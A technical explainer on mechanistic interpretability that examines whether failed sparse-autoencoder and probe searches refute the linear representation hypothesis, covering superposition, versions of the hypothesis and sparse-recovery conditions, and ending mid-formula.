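# Telling a failed interpretability method from a false hypothesis about how networks represent features

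## Background: features, directions and the methods that search for them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Much of it assumes that a network represents each property of its input, such as "mentions tennis" or "is written in French", as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis and have built tools on it, above all the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns a list of directions from the first one's internal numbers. Sometimes these tools do not find properties that researchers had good reason to expect. Either the tool failed or the assumption is false, and researchers cannot tell which from the missing properties alone.

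### Activations, features and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries, so an activation is a point in 2,304-dimensional space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word more narrowly, for a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour. The broader definition is more useful when it is unclear whether or how the network stores a property, because it separates the property from the way the network represents it.

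An obvious first guess is that each feature has its own neuron, that is, its own entry in the vector. Many neurons, however, respond to several unrelated things; researchers call them polysemantic. In many parts of a network, moreover, no operation singles out the individual entries, so a feature has no reason to line up with one of them. The field therefore turned from neurons to directions. On this view an activation $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum

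$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\mathbf{f}_j ,$$

where $\mathbf{f}_j$ is the feature direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is the strength of that feature in the input. Most of the $a_j$ are zero on any one input, since most texts are not about tennis.

A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. If the network stores more than $n$ features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

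Overlapping directions can produce false readings, as in a network with a two-dimensional activation and three features: tennis, French and arithmetic. On a clock face, the tennis direction points to twelve, French to four and arithmetic to eight. Each arrow is one unit long, and any two are 120 degrees apart. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this arrangement. Each feature's reading is the dot product of the activation with its arrow. An English text with no arithmetic, in which tennis has strength 2, gives an activation two units long towards twelve. The readings are 2 for tennis and −1 for each of the others, which should be 0. Strengths in this example are never negative, so a ReLU (the function that turns negative numbers into zero) corrects both false readings, and two numbers are enough to represent all three features here without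 error.

This readout gives wrong strengths when features occur together. A French text about tennis, with both strengths at 1, gives an activation one unit long pointing towards two o'clock. The dot products are now ½, ½ and −1, so the readout returns both features at half their true strength. A better decoder could recover the true strengths, because only one combination of at most two features with non-negative strengths produces that activation. But if all three features occur at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as for a text with none of them, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. The first error comes from the readout and the second from information lost in storage, but someone who sees only wrong answers cannot easily tell which is the cause.

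Superposition in large models is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it. Shi and colleagues point out that two features can make the same two neurons respond even when their directions are perpendicular and so don't overlap, if those directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, arguing that the field misread its classic examples and that most neurons in current models have one main function.

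### Linear probes

The linear probe is the simpler of the two main tools. A researcher chooses a feature in advance, collects inputs with and without it, and records the network's activation $\mathbf{x}$ on each. The researcher then fits a vector $\mathbf{v}$ and an offset $c$ so that $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}+c$ predicts whether the input has the feature, and tests the predictions on new inputs. This is supervised learning, with labels that come from outside the network. According to Barez and colleagues, this kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether a classifier could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations.

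A high score shows that a linear function can extract the information, but not that the network uses it or that $\mathbf{v}$ is the feature direction. The vector that best predicts a label is usually tilted away from any other features that overlap with the feature direction. Shi and colleagues therefore treat reading a feature's value and recovering its direction as separate claims that need separate evidence.

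Low scores are harder to interpret, as an even smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows. The activation is a single number, $x = a_1 - a_2$, where each feature is independently present (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise absent (0). One readout takes the positive part of $x$ as the first feature and the negative part as the second. It is wrong only when both features are present. At $p = 1\%$ this happens for one input in ten thousand, and the readout explains about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout explains 50%, however rare the features become. A linear probe can therefore do badly even when the activation is exactly a sum of feature directions, as the hypothesis requires.

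### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody can list in advance every feature that a large model might represent, so the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to find features without such a list. Its training is unsupervised, meaning that it uses activations without labels. The SAE learns a set of directions, called the dictionary, from which it can rebuild each activation using only a few directions at a time. Each direction in the dictionary is called an atom. The idea comes from sparse coding, which neuroscientists and statisticians were using decades before language models.

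An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a sparse code $\mathbf{z}$, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j .$$

The entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are the latents, and $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The vectors $\mathbf{d}_j$ are the atoms, which are the SAE's estimates of the feature directions $\mathbf{f}_j$. The dictionary usually has many more atoms than the activation has dimensions. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents, 32 for each activation dimension, and set them so that between 80 and 320 latents were active on a typical token.

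Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{z}\|_1\right].$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of the latents, so using many of them raises the loss; $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first term. Researchers usually also fix the length of the atoms, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every latent and doubling every atom. The true features do not appear in this loss, but researchers hope that a dictionary that reconstructs well and sparsely will consist of them.

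The L1 penalty has a known side effect, which is that it shrinks the latents that should be active along with those that should not. Several variants of the SAE change how the code becomes sparse, and one changes how the dictionary is organised:

- ReLU SAEs, the original kind, set negative values to zero and leave the rest of the sparsity to the L1 penalty.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, pass values above it unchanged and set everything below it to zero.
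- TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest latents on each input.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest latents across a whole batch, so that the average is $k$ but a complicated input can use more than a simple one.
- Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself, so that the smallest tends to hold the most general features.

### Measuring success

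Researchers describe an SAE first by two numbers that need no knowledge of the true features. L0 is the number of latents active on an input, usually as an average over inputs. Explained variance measures reconstruction:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]\|_2^2}.$$

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activation every time. Explained variance is best read alongside the number of latents used, because almost any SAE can raise it by using more latents.

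Recovery is the quantity of real interest, and it does need the true directions. For each true direction $\mathbf{f}_i$, take the atom that points most nearly the same way and record the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{match}(\mathbf{f}_i) = \max_j \frac{\mathbf{f}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{f}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}.$$

Recovery is the share of true features whose match exceeds a threshold. Korznikov and colleagues use a threshold of 0.8, which allows an angle of up to 37 degrees. Some other papers use 0.9, or 26 degrees, so a recovery rate is hard to interpret without its threshold. Chance matches are unlikely at either threshold because two random directions in the 100-dimensional space of Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in absolute value. Recovery is also lenient in that it doesn't penalize atoms that match no true feature.

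The true directions are known only for artificial data. On a real language model, researchers use substitutes: explained variance, whether a short description predicts when a latent is active, whether single latents predict labelled concepts, and whether editing a latent changes the model's output as intended. None of these measures how well a method recovers the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues found on synthetic data that a method can reconstruct the data well while recovering the true directions very poorly.

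### What a negative result tests

Suppose a team trains an SAE on a model that answers questions about tennis well. The team expects to find a latent that responds to tennis, but finds none. Six things had to be true for the team to find one.

1. The feature exists as a direction. The network adds a fixed vector to the activation, in proportion to how strongly the text concerns tennis. If it stores sports along a curve instead, no single atom can capture them.
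2. The data determine the directions. If tennis and rackets always appeared together in the training text, at the same relative strength, no analysis of the activations could split them into two atoms.
3. The training objective favours the true dictionary over its rivals. It may not: where French and tennis often occur together, a single atom for "French tennis" saves an active latent each time and can lower the loss.
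4. The optimizer reaches that dictionary. Training starts from random weights, runs for a limited time and may settle on something worse, particularly for features that it rarely encounters.
5. The encoder reads the code correctly. An SAE's encoder is one matrix multiplication and a threshold, and even with perfect atoms it can return wrong strengths, like the readout on the clock face.
6. The metric and the labels register the feature. A good atom can fall just short of the matching threshold, or the labels can mark every text with the word "court" as tennis.

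Only the first of these is the linear representation hypothesis. A failed search shows that at least one of the six is false. As Pierre Duhem argued about physics in 1906, an experiment tests a group of assumptions together, and a wrong prediction does not show which of them is false.

Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the evidence. If each of the other five conditions holds independently with probability 0.9, all five hold 59% of the time, so the search fails in 41% of cases even when the feature is a direction. If the search is certain to fail when the feature is not a direction, a failure multiplies the odds against the hypothesis by only about 2.4. If each of the five probabilities is 0.99 instead, a failure multiplies those odds by about 20. A negative result is therefore strong evidence against the hypothesis only if someone has carefully checked the other conditions.

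Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They write that when a researcher looks for a grammatical distinction and does not find it, the cause may still be the choice of representation, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data or the encoding procedure. They also warn against treating an inactive latent as proof of missing information, because a more specialised latent may be active in its place for some inputs. They advise varying the suspected cause while holding the other conditions equal.

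Positive results need the same care. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) notes that probes, SAEs and other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found "brain activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. The paper proposes treating an interpretability method as a statistical estimator and testing its findings against explicit alternatives. Negative results also need explicit alternatives, which the six conditions supply.

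The question has become practical because laboratories are deciding how much to invest in this kind of work. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards research likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months and towards descriptions of model cognition at other levels of abstraction. The reasons include the need to investigate real cases of misbehaviour and the worry that models' written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking. Google DeepMind's team had announced its own move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Some newer tools need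 no dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Whether dictionaries deserve a second attempt depends on why they have fallen short. Engineers can fix a weak encoder or a badly chosen loss, but better training will not help an SAE find single directions for features that the network stores in some other form.

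## What the linear representation hypothesis claims, and what would refute it

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several different claims, and whether a network stores a feature "in some other form" depends on which forms the claim in question allows. In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) recalled setting out to decide whether the hypothesis was true and soon asking what it meant. An observation that refutes one version may not refute another, so the versions need to be distinguished.

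### Features as directions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study of very small networks, made the name popular. It divides the hypothesis into two properties. Decomposability means that an activation breaks down into features, each of which keeps its meaning whatever the values of the others. Linearity means that the activation is a sum of scaled feature directions. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear, so the network can use any amount of non-linear computation to detect that a text is about tennis.

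This version predicts that if two texts differ only in how strongly they concern tennis, subtracting the network's activation on one from its activation on the other gives a multiple of the same vector, whether the texts are French or English. Doubling the difference in strength should double the length of the result. If the result changes direction when the language changes, or if a greater difference in strength changes its direction instead of its length, the network does not store tennis as a direction.

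Elhage and colleagues expected networks to work this way because most of their computation is matrix multiplication, and a neuron can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. They also described an alternative. Suppose a network has to store two numbers $x$ and $y$, both between 0 and 1, in a single number $t$. It could divide the range of $x$ into three bands:

$$t = \frac{\lfloor 3x \rfloor + y}{3}.$$

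For $x = 0.5$ and $y = 0.2$, this gives $t = 0.4$. Multiplying $t$ by three gives 1.2. The whole part, 1, shows that $x$ lies in the middle band, and the fractional part, 0.2, is $y$. A network could compute a smoothed version of this scheme, which would still lose less information than storing the average of the two numbers. Elhage and colleagues doubted that large models use such schemes widely, because packing and unpacking the numbers takes extra neurons and gradient descent may struggle to learn how.

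Whether the scheme is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge of representations in general. It looks like a counterexample if the feature is $x$, because $t$ rises with $x$ in jumps. But if the feature is the band $b$ (0, 1 or 2), then $t = b/3 + y/3$, which is a sum of features with fixed weights.

"Toy Models of Superposition" considers three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron. It tentatively uses the last. But a neuron is a direction in activation space, so this definition comes close to assuming the hypothesis. If networks of every size stored some property along a curve and never gave it a neuron, the property would not be a feature under this definition, so it could not be evidence against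 the hypothesis.

### Word pairs, probes and steering vectors

Pairs of words can define a feature independently of the network. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept such as male/female by pairs that differ only in that concept, like king and queen or man and woman. They separate three claims that researchers had made under one name. In the subspace form, the difference between the two words' vectors points the same way for every pair. In the measurement form, a linear probe can read the concept from the activation. In the intervention form, adding a fixed vector (a steering vector) to the activation changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

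The three are connected at the last layer of a language model. Write $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ for the activation there and $\boldsymbol{\gamma}(y)$ for the vector that the model holds for each possible next word $y$. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\boldsymbol{\lambda}\cdot\boldsymbol{\gamma}(y))$, so

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \boldsymbol{\lambda}\cdot\big(\boldsymbol{\gamma}(\text{queen})-\boldsymbol{\gamma}(\text{king})\big).$$

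If the difference for every male/female pair is a positive multiple of one vector $\bar{\boldsymbol{\gamma}}$, then $\bar{\boldsymbol{\gamma}}$ works as a probe for all of them. Intervening requires a vector that has a positive dot product with $\bar{\boldsymbol{\gamma}}$ and a zero dot product with the corresponding vector for every concept that can vary independently of male/female, such as English/French. Adding this vector to $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" but does not change the odds of "roi" against "king".

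The equation also shows that a single successful probe proves little at this layer. The log-odds between any two words are linear in $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ because of how the model computes probabilities, whether or not the words are related. The testable claim is that many pairs share one direction. A concept whose pairs are no better aligned than random pairs of words would therefore be evidence against the subspace form. A probe direction that works for some pairs and fails for others would be evidence against the measurement form, and a steering vector that also shifts unrelated concepts would be evidence against the intervention form.

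Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using word pairs for each concept. For each pair, they averaged the vector differences of the concept's other pairs and measured how far the left-out pair's difference lay along that average. In 26 concepts, the real pairs were substantially better aligned than 100,000 random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, which is evidence against the subspace form for that concept, though the relation may also be too varied to count as one concept. The test was lenient, since the formal definition requires the differences to be exactly parallel and the pairs only had to align better than random ones. Steering also worked. After "Long live the", adding enough of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

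Another of their results is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Under a specially chosen measure of angle, most pairs of concepts had nearly perpendicular directions, as the theory predicts for concepts that can vary independently. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that this pattern appears practically everywhere, including where it should not, so its presence here cannot support the theory.

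The formal results cover only the last layer, and only concepts with a natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal.

### Some features or all of them

Showing that gender has a direction doesn't establish how many other features do. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024), an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis from a strong one. In the weak form, directions represent some or many of the features a network uses. In the strong form, they represent all or the vast majority. An SAE can be useful even if only the weak form is true, but showing that a model is safe by listing all its features and checking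 each one requires the strong form.

Smith doubted the strong form partly because a system can act on knowledge that it does not store as a separate item. For example, a chess program may choose a move because of a search through thousands of positions. It stores the choice somewhere in memory, but it need not store the reasons. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls such knowledge tacit. A network that reliably used some property without having a direction for it at any layer would be evidence against the strong form.

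How much evidence it would take to refute the hypothesis depends on its exact wording. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives Smith's strong form as "all features", which a single good counterexample refutes. Researchers have several, such as days of the week, which some models place on a circle. Smith's own wording, "all (or the vast majority of)", allows a few exceptions. Refuting that version requires knowing what share of features are exceptions, and nobody has a complete list of features from which to calculate it.

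Few researchers now defend the strong form of the hypothesis as generally true. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a demanding version of it "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some features well. Barez and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that its title would have been better with "is wrong" than with "could be wrong".

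In the comments under the essay, one reader thought that existing techniques could not distinguish a false strong form from a true one whose directions mean nothing to humans. Smith agreed that these are separate matters, since a network could compute entirely with directions even if many of them, like a loop counter in a program, correspond to nothing in the input. Another commenter asked what experiment could tell the two apart even in principle. Smith suggested looking for a structure that the network clearly uses in its computation but that does not break down into independent directions, as the circular features appear not to. A defender could still save the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely, which Smith described as a common move.

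Smith also predicted that if the strong form is true, and a network builds its activations from a fixed set of directions, a wide enough and well-tuned SAE should converge on those directions. Its performance curves might also change suddenly as the settings approach the right values. Smith knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models, and so became somewhat more pessimistic about the strong form. But as with any failed search, the method may be at fault, because SAEs with a badly chosen loss can disagree with one another even when a true set of directions exists.

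The essay called the weak form well supported, and a couple of readers marked that sentence with a shrug. In the comment thread *Aren't the MLPs in a transformer straightforward examples of this?*, Smith explained that the claim meant only that researchers can often find fairly uncontroversial examples of linear directions. Smith conceded that it was arguably a leap to go from those examples to "some or many features".

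### Why the claim needs limits on size and sparsity

"Wide enough" cannot mean arbitrarily wide. Smith repeats an observation by Leo Gao, then at OpenAI, that an SAE of unlimited width could learn one atom for each data point. The construction takes one line. Given any non-zero activations $\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_N$, set

$$\mathbf{d}_i = \frac{\mathbf{x}_i}{\|\mathbf{x}_i\|}, \qquad \mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}_i) = (0,\dots,0,\underbrace{\|\mathbf{x}_i\|}_{\text{position } i},0,\dots,0).$$

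A dictionary with one latent for each activation in a data set reconstructs every activation perfectly with a single active latent, so its explained variance is 1 and its L0 is 1. It works equally well for a trained network, an untrained one and a table of random numbers. The bare claim that activations have a sparse dictionary is therefore true of any finite data set and gives no information about networks.

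The hypothesis has content only if it limits both the number of atoms in the dictionary and the number active on an input. Limiting the size of the dictionary alone is not enough, because two atoms for each entry of the activation, one positive and one negative, can rebuild any activation exactly. For Gemma-2-2B that takes only 4,608 atoms, far fewer than in most SAEs, but up to 2,304 of them are active at once.

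Memorisation can also be partial and harder to notice. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An SAE with spare capacity might learn nine atoms, one for each combination such as "red triangle", instead of six for the individual colours and shapes. It would reconstruct the activations as well as the true dictionary does, but with one active latent per input instead of two, so it would score better on L0.

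Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state the hypothesis with limits built in. Their basic object is an $(m,k,\gamma)$-dictionary: a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ whose columns are $m$ atoms of length 1, together with a code $\mathbf{u}(x)$ that has at most $k$ non-zero entries, none of them negative. The atoms must also satisfy

$$\|\mathbf{B}\mathbf{v}\|_2 \ge \gamma\,\|\mathbf{v}\|_2 \quad\text{for every } \mathbf{v} \text{ with at most } 2k \text{ non-zero entries},$$

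where $\gamma$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Writing $f(x)$ for the network's representation of an input $x$, they then postulate that for some $M$ and $K$ there is an $(M,K,\gamma)$-dictionary $\mathbf{A},\mathbf{z}$ such that

$$f(x) = \mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{z}(x) \quad\text{for all inputs } x.$$

The inequality, called a lower restricted isometry property, ensures that an activation determines its code. If two codes with at most $k$ active entries gave the same activation, their difference $\mathbf{v}$ would have at most $2k$ non-zero entries and $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{v}$ would be zero. The inequality then forces $\mathbf{v}$ to be zero, so the codes are identical. Reading the code from the activation may still require a non-linear method. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng treat linear accessibility, which means that the code can be read linearly,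 as a separate and stronger claim.

The same inequality rules out the dictionary with one atom per input. For two atoms whose cosine is $c$, putting $1$ and $-1$ in the corresponding entries of $\mathbf{v}$ gives $\|\mathbf{B}\mathbf{v}\|^2/\|\mathbf{v}\|^2 = 1-c$. If $\gamma = 0.5$, the cosine cannot exceed 0.75, so any two atoms must be at least 41 degrees apart. The activations of two texts that differ by a comma are often much closer than that, in which case the texts cannot each have their own atom.

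Refuting the postulate directly is still difficult. It requires every activation to lie in the span of at most $K$ atoms from one fixed dictionary, so a critic would have to show that no dictionary of size $M$ achieves this. No one can search all possible dictionaries, and an SAE that fails to find a suitable one may simply have trained badly. The postulate also doesn't give values for $M$ and $K$, so if a critic somehow ruled out a dictionary of 100,000 atoms, a defender could propose a million. Taken literally, though, the postulate's exact equality is too easy to refute, because the slightest noise in an activation would violate it, so a practical test also needs a stated tolerance. Peng and colleagues instead derive consequences of the postulate, including conditions under which the dictionary is unique, and test predictions about SAEs that follow from it.

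### Fixing the feature before the test

Lee and colleagues argue that most researchers rely on a version of the hypothesis that no experiment can refute. They counted 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Many of these papers cite the hypothesis to justify a linear method such as a probe, an SAE or a steering vector. They usually assume, without saying so, only the weak form, which claims that some features are directions. One positive example confirms this claim, and no number of failures contradicts it, because a defender can always reply, as Lee and colleagues put it, that the failed case "wasn't one of the *some* features."

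Redefining a feature can be legitimate, though. Researchers trained a small language model on records of the board game Othello and then probed its activations for the contents of each square. Linear probes for "black" versus "white" reached only 62–75% accuracy, which might have suggested a non-linear representation. But linear probes for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The new definition was useful because, unlike a bare claim that black and white are "not real features", it implied a prediction that could have failed.

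The data matter as well. GloVe, an early method for representing words as vectors, scored 75% on one set of analogies of the form "man is to woman as king is to what?" and below 30% on a larger and more varied set. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim must fix four things in advance: the model $M$, the layer or other location $l$, the feature $f$ and the distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$. The feature's definition includes a correct value $y_f(x)$ for each input, a loss $\ell_f$ for wrong answers and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The feature then counts as linearly represented if some matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and offset $\mathbf{b}$ satisfy

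$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ell_f\big(\mathbf{W}\,\mathbf{h}(x)+\mathbf{b},\; y_f(x)\big)\Big]\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $\mathbf{h}(x)$ is the activation at $l$. A second, separate claim is that the model uses this representation, which requires an intervention on the activation to produce the corresponding change in the output.

Either claim can be false. For the usual losses, the best linear function is easy to compute, so a researcher can come much closer to ruling out every $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ than to ruling out every dictionary.

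But this tests linear readout, which is not what an SAE needs. Both features in Shi and colleagues' example $x = a_1 - a_2$ have directions, but they would fail Lee and colleagues' test with a strict tolerance, because a linear readout explains only half of each one's variance. The test can also pass features that share no single direction. If the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle, and $\mathbf{W}$ computes the dot product of the activation with each of the seven points, the largest dot product always identifies the right day, so the days pass with perfect accuracy. If the feature is instead the day's number from 1 to 7, the best linear readout explains only about 66% of the variance.

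A more precise claim is also less general. A failed test for tennis at one layer of one model, on one collection of texts, is not direct evidence about the next layer or the next feature. Lee and colleagues identify a gap of this kind in the existing evidence, since the theory of Park and colleagues applies to the last layer, while probing and steering usually work best in the middle of the network. A researcher who uses the hypothesis to justify an SAE on a middle layer needs evidence from that layer.

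### Which representations count as the same

Even when the model and the feature are fixed, it remains open what kind of object the "direction" is. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims, which differ in which changes to a representation they count as only changes of description. These changes form a mathematical group, such as the rotations or all invertible linear maps. A conclusion about the representation should not depend on which of the equivalent descriptions a researcher uses.

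A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the tennis direction be $(1,0)$ and the French direction $(1,1)$, so that strengths $a_T$ and $a_F$ give the activation $(a_T+a_F,\;a_F)$. The probe vector that recovers $a_T$ exactly is $(1,-1)$, which is at 45 degrees to the tennis direction. Steering by adding this probe vector to the activation raises $a_T$ by 2 but also lowers $a_F$ by 1. A failed attempt to steer with a probe vector is therefore not evidence that tennis lacks a direction.

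Now suppose we multiply the second coordinate by 10 and divide the weights that read it by 10. The network computes the same thing as before and the tennis direction is still $(1,0)$, but the probe vector is now $(1,-0.1)$ and the angle between the two has shrunk from 45 degrees to about 6. Whether the two "agree" therefore depends on the choice of units. Park and colleagues had noticed the same freedom at the last layer, where any invertible linear map of the activations leaves the model's probabilities unchanged if the word vectors change to compensate, so they needed a special measure of angle. Yao and colleagues show that whether this problem arises depends on where in the network one looks. In standard dot-product attention, the query and key vectors (which determine how much one token draws on another) allow any such map, so ordinary angles there depend on the choice of coordinates.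 That change of coordinates does not affect the main activations passed from layer to layer, so it gives no reason to reject comparisons of angles between them.

Researchers can move between these claims within a single study without saying so. Yao and colleagues give the example of work on refusal by Arditi and others, who averaged a model's activations on two sets of prompts and took the difference. They added this vector to activations at its full length and also removed its direction from activations. Only the addition depends on the vector's size. Both interventions worked, and the researchers reported them as evidence for one "refusal direction". Yao and colleagues consider both operations valid but think they support different claims.

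Other versions of the hypothesis allow a feature to occupy a plane or a larger subspace instead of a line. A circular representation of the days of the week refutes the claim that every feature has a single direction, but it is compatible with the claim that every feature has a subspace, since a circle lies in a plane. The subspace claim must limit the subspace's dimension to be refutable, because the whole activation space is also a subspace and contains every feature that the activation could represent.

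## When a sparse code can be recovered at all

A researcher who knew every feature direction in a layer would still have to work out which features are active in a given activation, and how strongly. Whether this recovery is possible depends on how many features share the layer, how many are active at once, and the kind of decoder used. A weak decoder can miss features that the activation contains, so its failures are little evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Compressed sensing, the theory of when such recovery is possible, assumes the directions are known, and learning them from data is a separate and harder problem.

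### Many codes for one activation

Let $\mathbf{F}$ be the matrix whose $m$ columns are the feature directions, and let $\mathbf{a}$ list the strengths of the features. If the layer has $n$ dimensions, the hypothesis gives $n$ equations in $m$ unknowns:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{F}\mathbf{a}.$$

When $m$ is larger than $n$, some non-zero vectors $\mathbf{v}$ satisfy $\mathbf{F}\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{0}$. Adding any multiple of such a vector to the code leaves the activation unchanged, so every activation has infinitely many codes.

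On the clock face with tennis at twelve, French at four and arithmetic at eight, the three arrows add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount $t$ doesn't change the activation. A text with tennis at strength 2 has the code $(2,0,0)$, but $(3,1,1)$, $(1,-1,-1)$ and every other code of the form $(2+t,\,t,\,t)$ give the same activation. Only $(2,0,0)$ has a single active feature, so if we know that just one feature is active, we can recover the code from the activation.

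Recovery is harder when two features are active. The codes $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,-1)$ give the same activation, so a search for the sparsest code would return $(0,0,-1)$ even when the true code is $(1,1,0)$. If strengths cannot be negative, $(1,1,0)$ is the only code with at most two active features that gives this activation. In both cases, recovery depends on an assumption about which codes can occur, and we cannot derive that assumption from the activation.

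### Spark and restricted isometry

Some sets of feature directions are dependent, which means that a combination of them, with coefficients that are not all zero, adds up to zero. The spark of $\mathbf{F}$ is the size of the smallest such set:

$$\operatorname{spark}(\mathbf{F}) = \min\{\|\mathbf{v}\|_0 : \mathbf{F}\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{0},\ \mathbf{v}\neq\mathbf{0}\},$$

where $\|\mathbf{v}\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries of $\mathbf{v}$. The clock face has a spark of 3. Call a code $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are non-zero. Every $k$-sparse code is then the only $k$-sparse code for its activation exactly when the spark exceeds $2k$.

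The factor of two arises because two $k$-sparse codes may use entirely different features, so their difference can have up to $2k$ non-zero entries. Peng and colleagues' postulate uses the same argument. Conversely, if some $2k$ or fewer directions are linearly dependent, moving about half of the terms in their dependence equation to the other side gives two $k$-sparse codes for the same activation. On the clock face, rewriting $\mathbf{f}_1+\mathbf{f}_2+\mathbf{f}_3=\mathbf{0}$ as $\mathbf{f}_1+\mathbf{f}_2=-\mathbf{f}_3$ gives the two confusable codes.

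Any $n+1$ vectors in $n$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most $n+1$. In a layer 4,096 wide, no dictionary can guarantee that a code with more than 2,048 active features is unique. Directions drawn at random reach the maximum spark, but just three linearly dependent directions reduce it to at most 3. For example, if the direction for "French tennis" is a mixture of those for French and tennis, uniqueness is guaranteed only for texts with one active feature.

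Spark registers exact dependence only. When three directions almost cancel, two different codes produce almost the same activation, and a little noise makes them indistinguishable. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced a graded measure while studying how to correct errors in transmitted messages. For each $s$, the restricted isometry constant $\delta_s$ is the smallest number for which

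$$(1-\delta_s)\|\mathbf{v}\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|\mathbf{F}\mathbf{v}\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta_s)\|\mathbf{v}\|_2^2 \quad\text{for every } \mathbf{v} \text{ with at most } s \text{ non-zero entries.}$$

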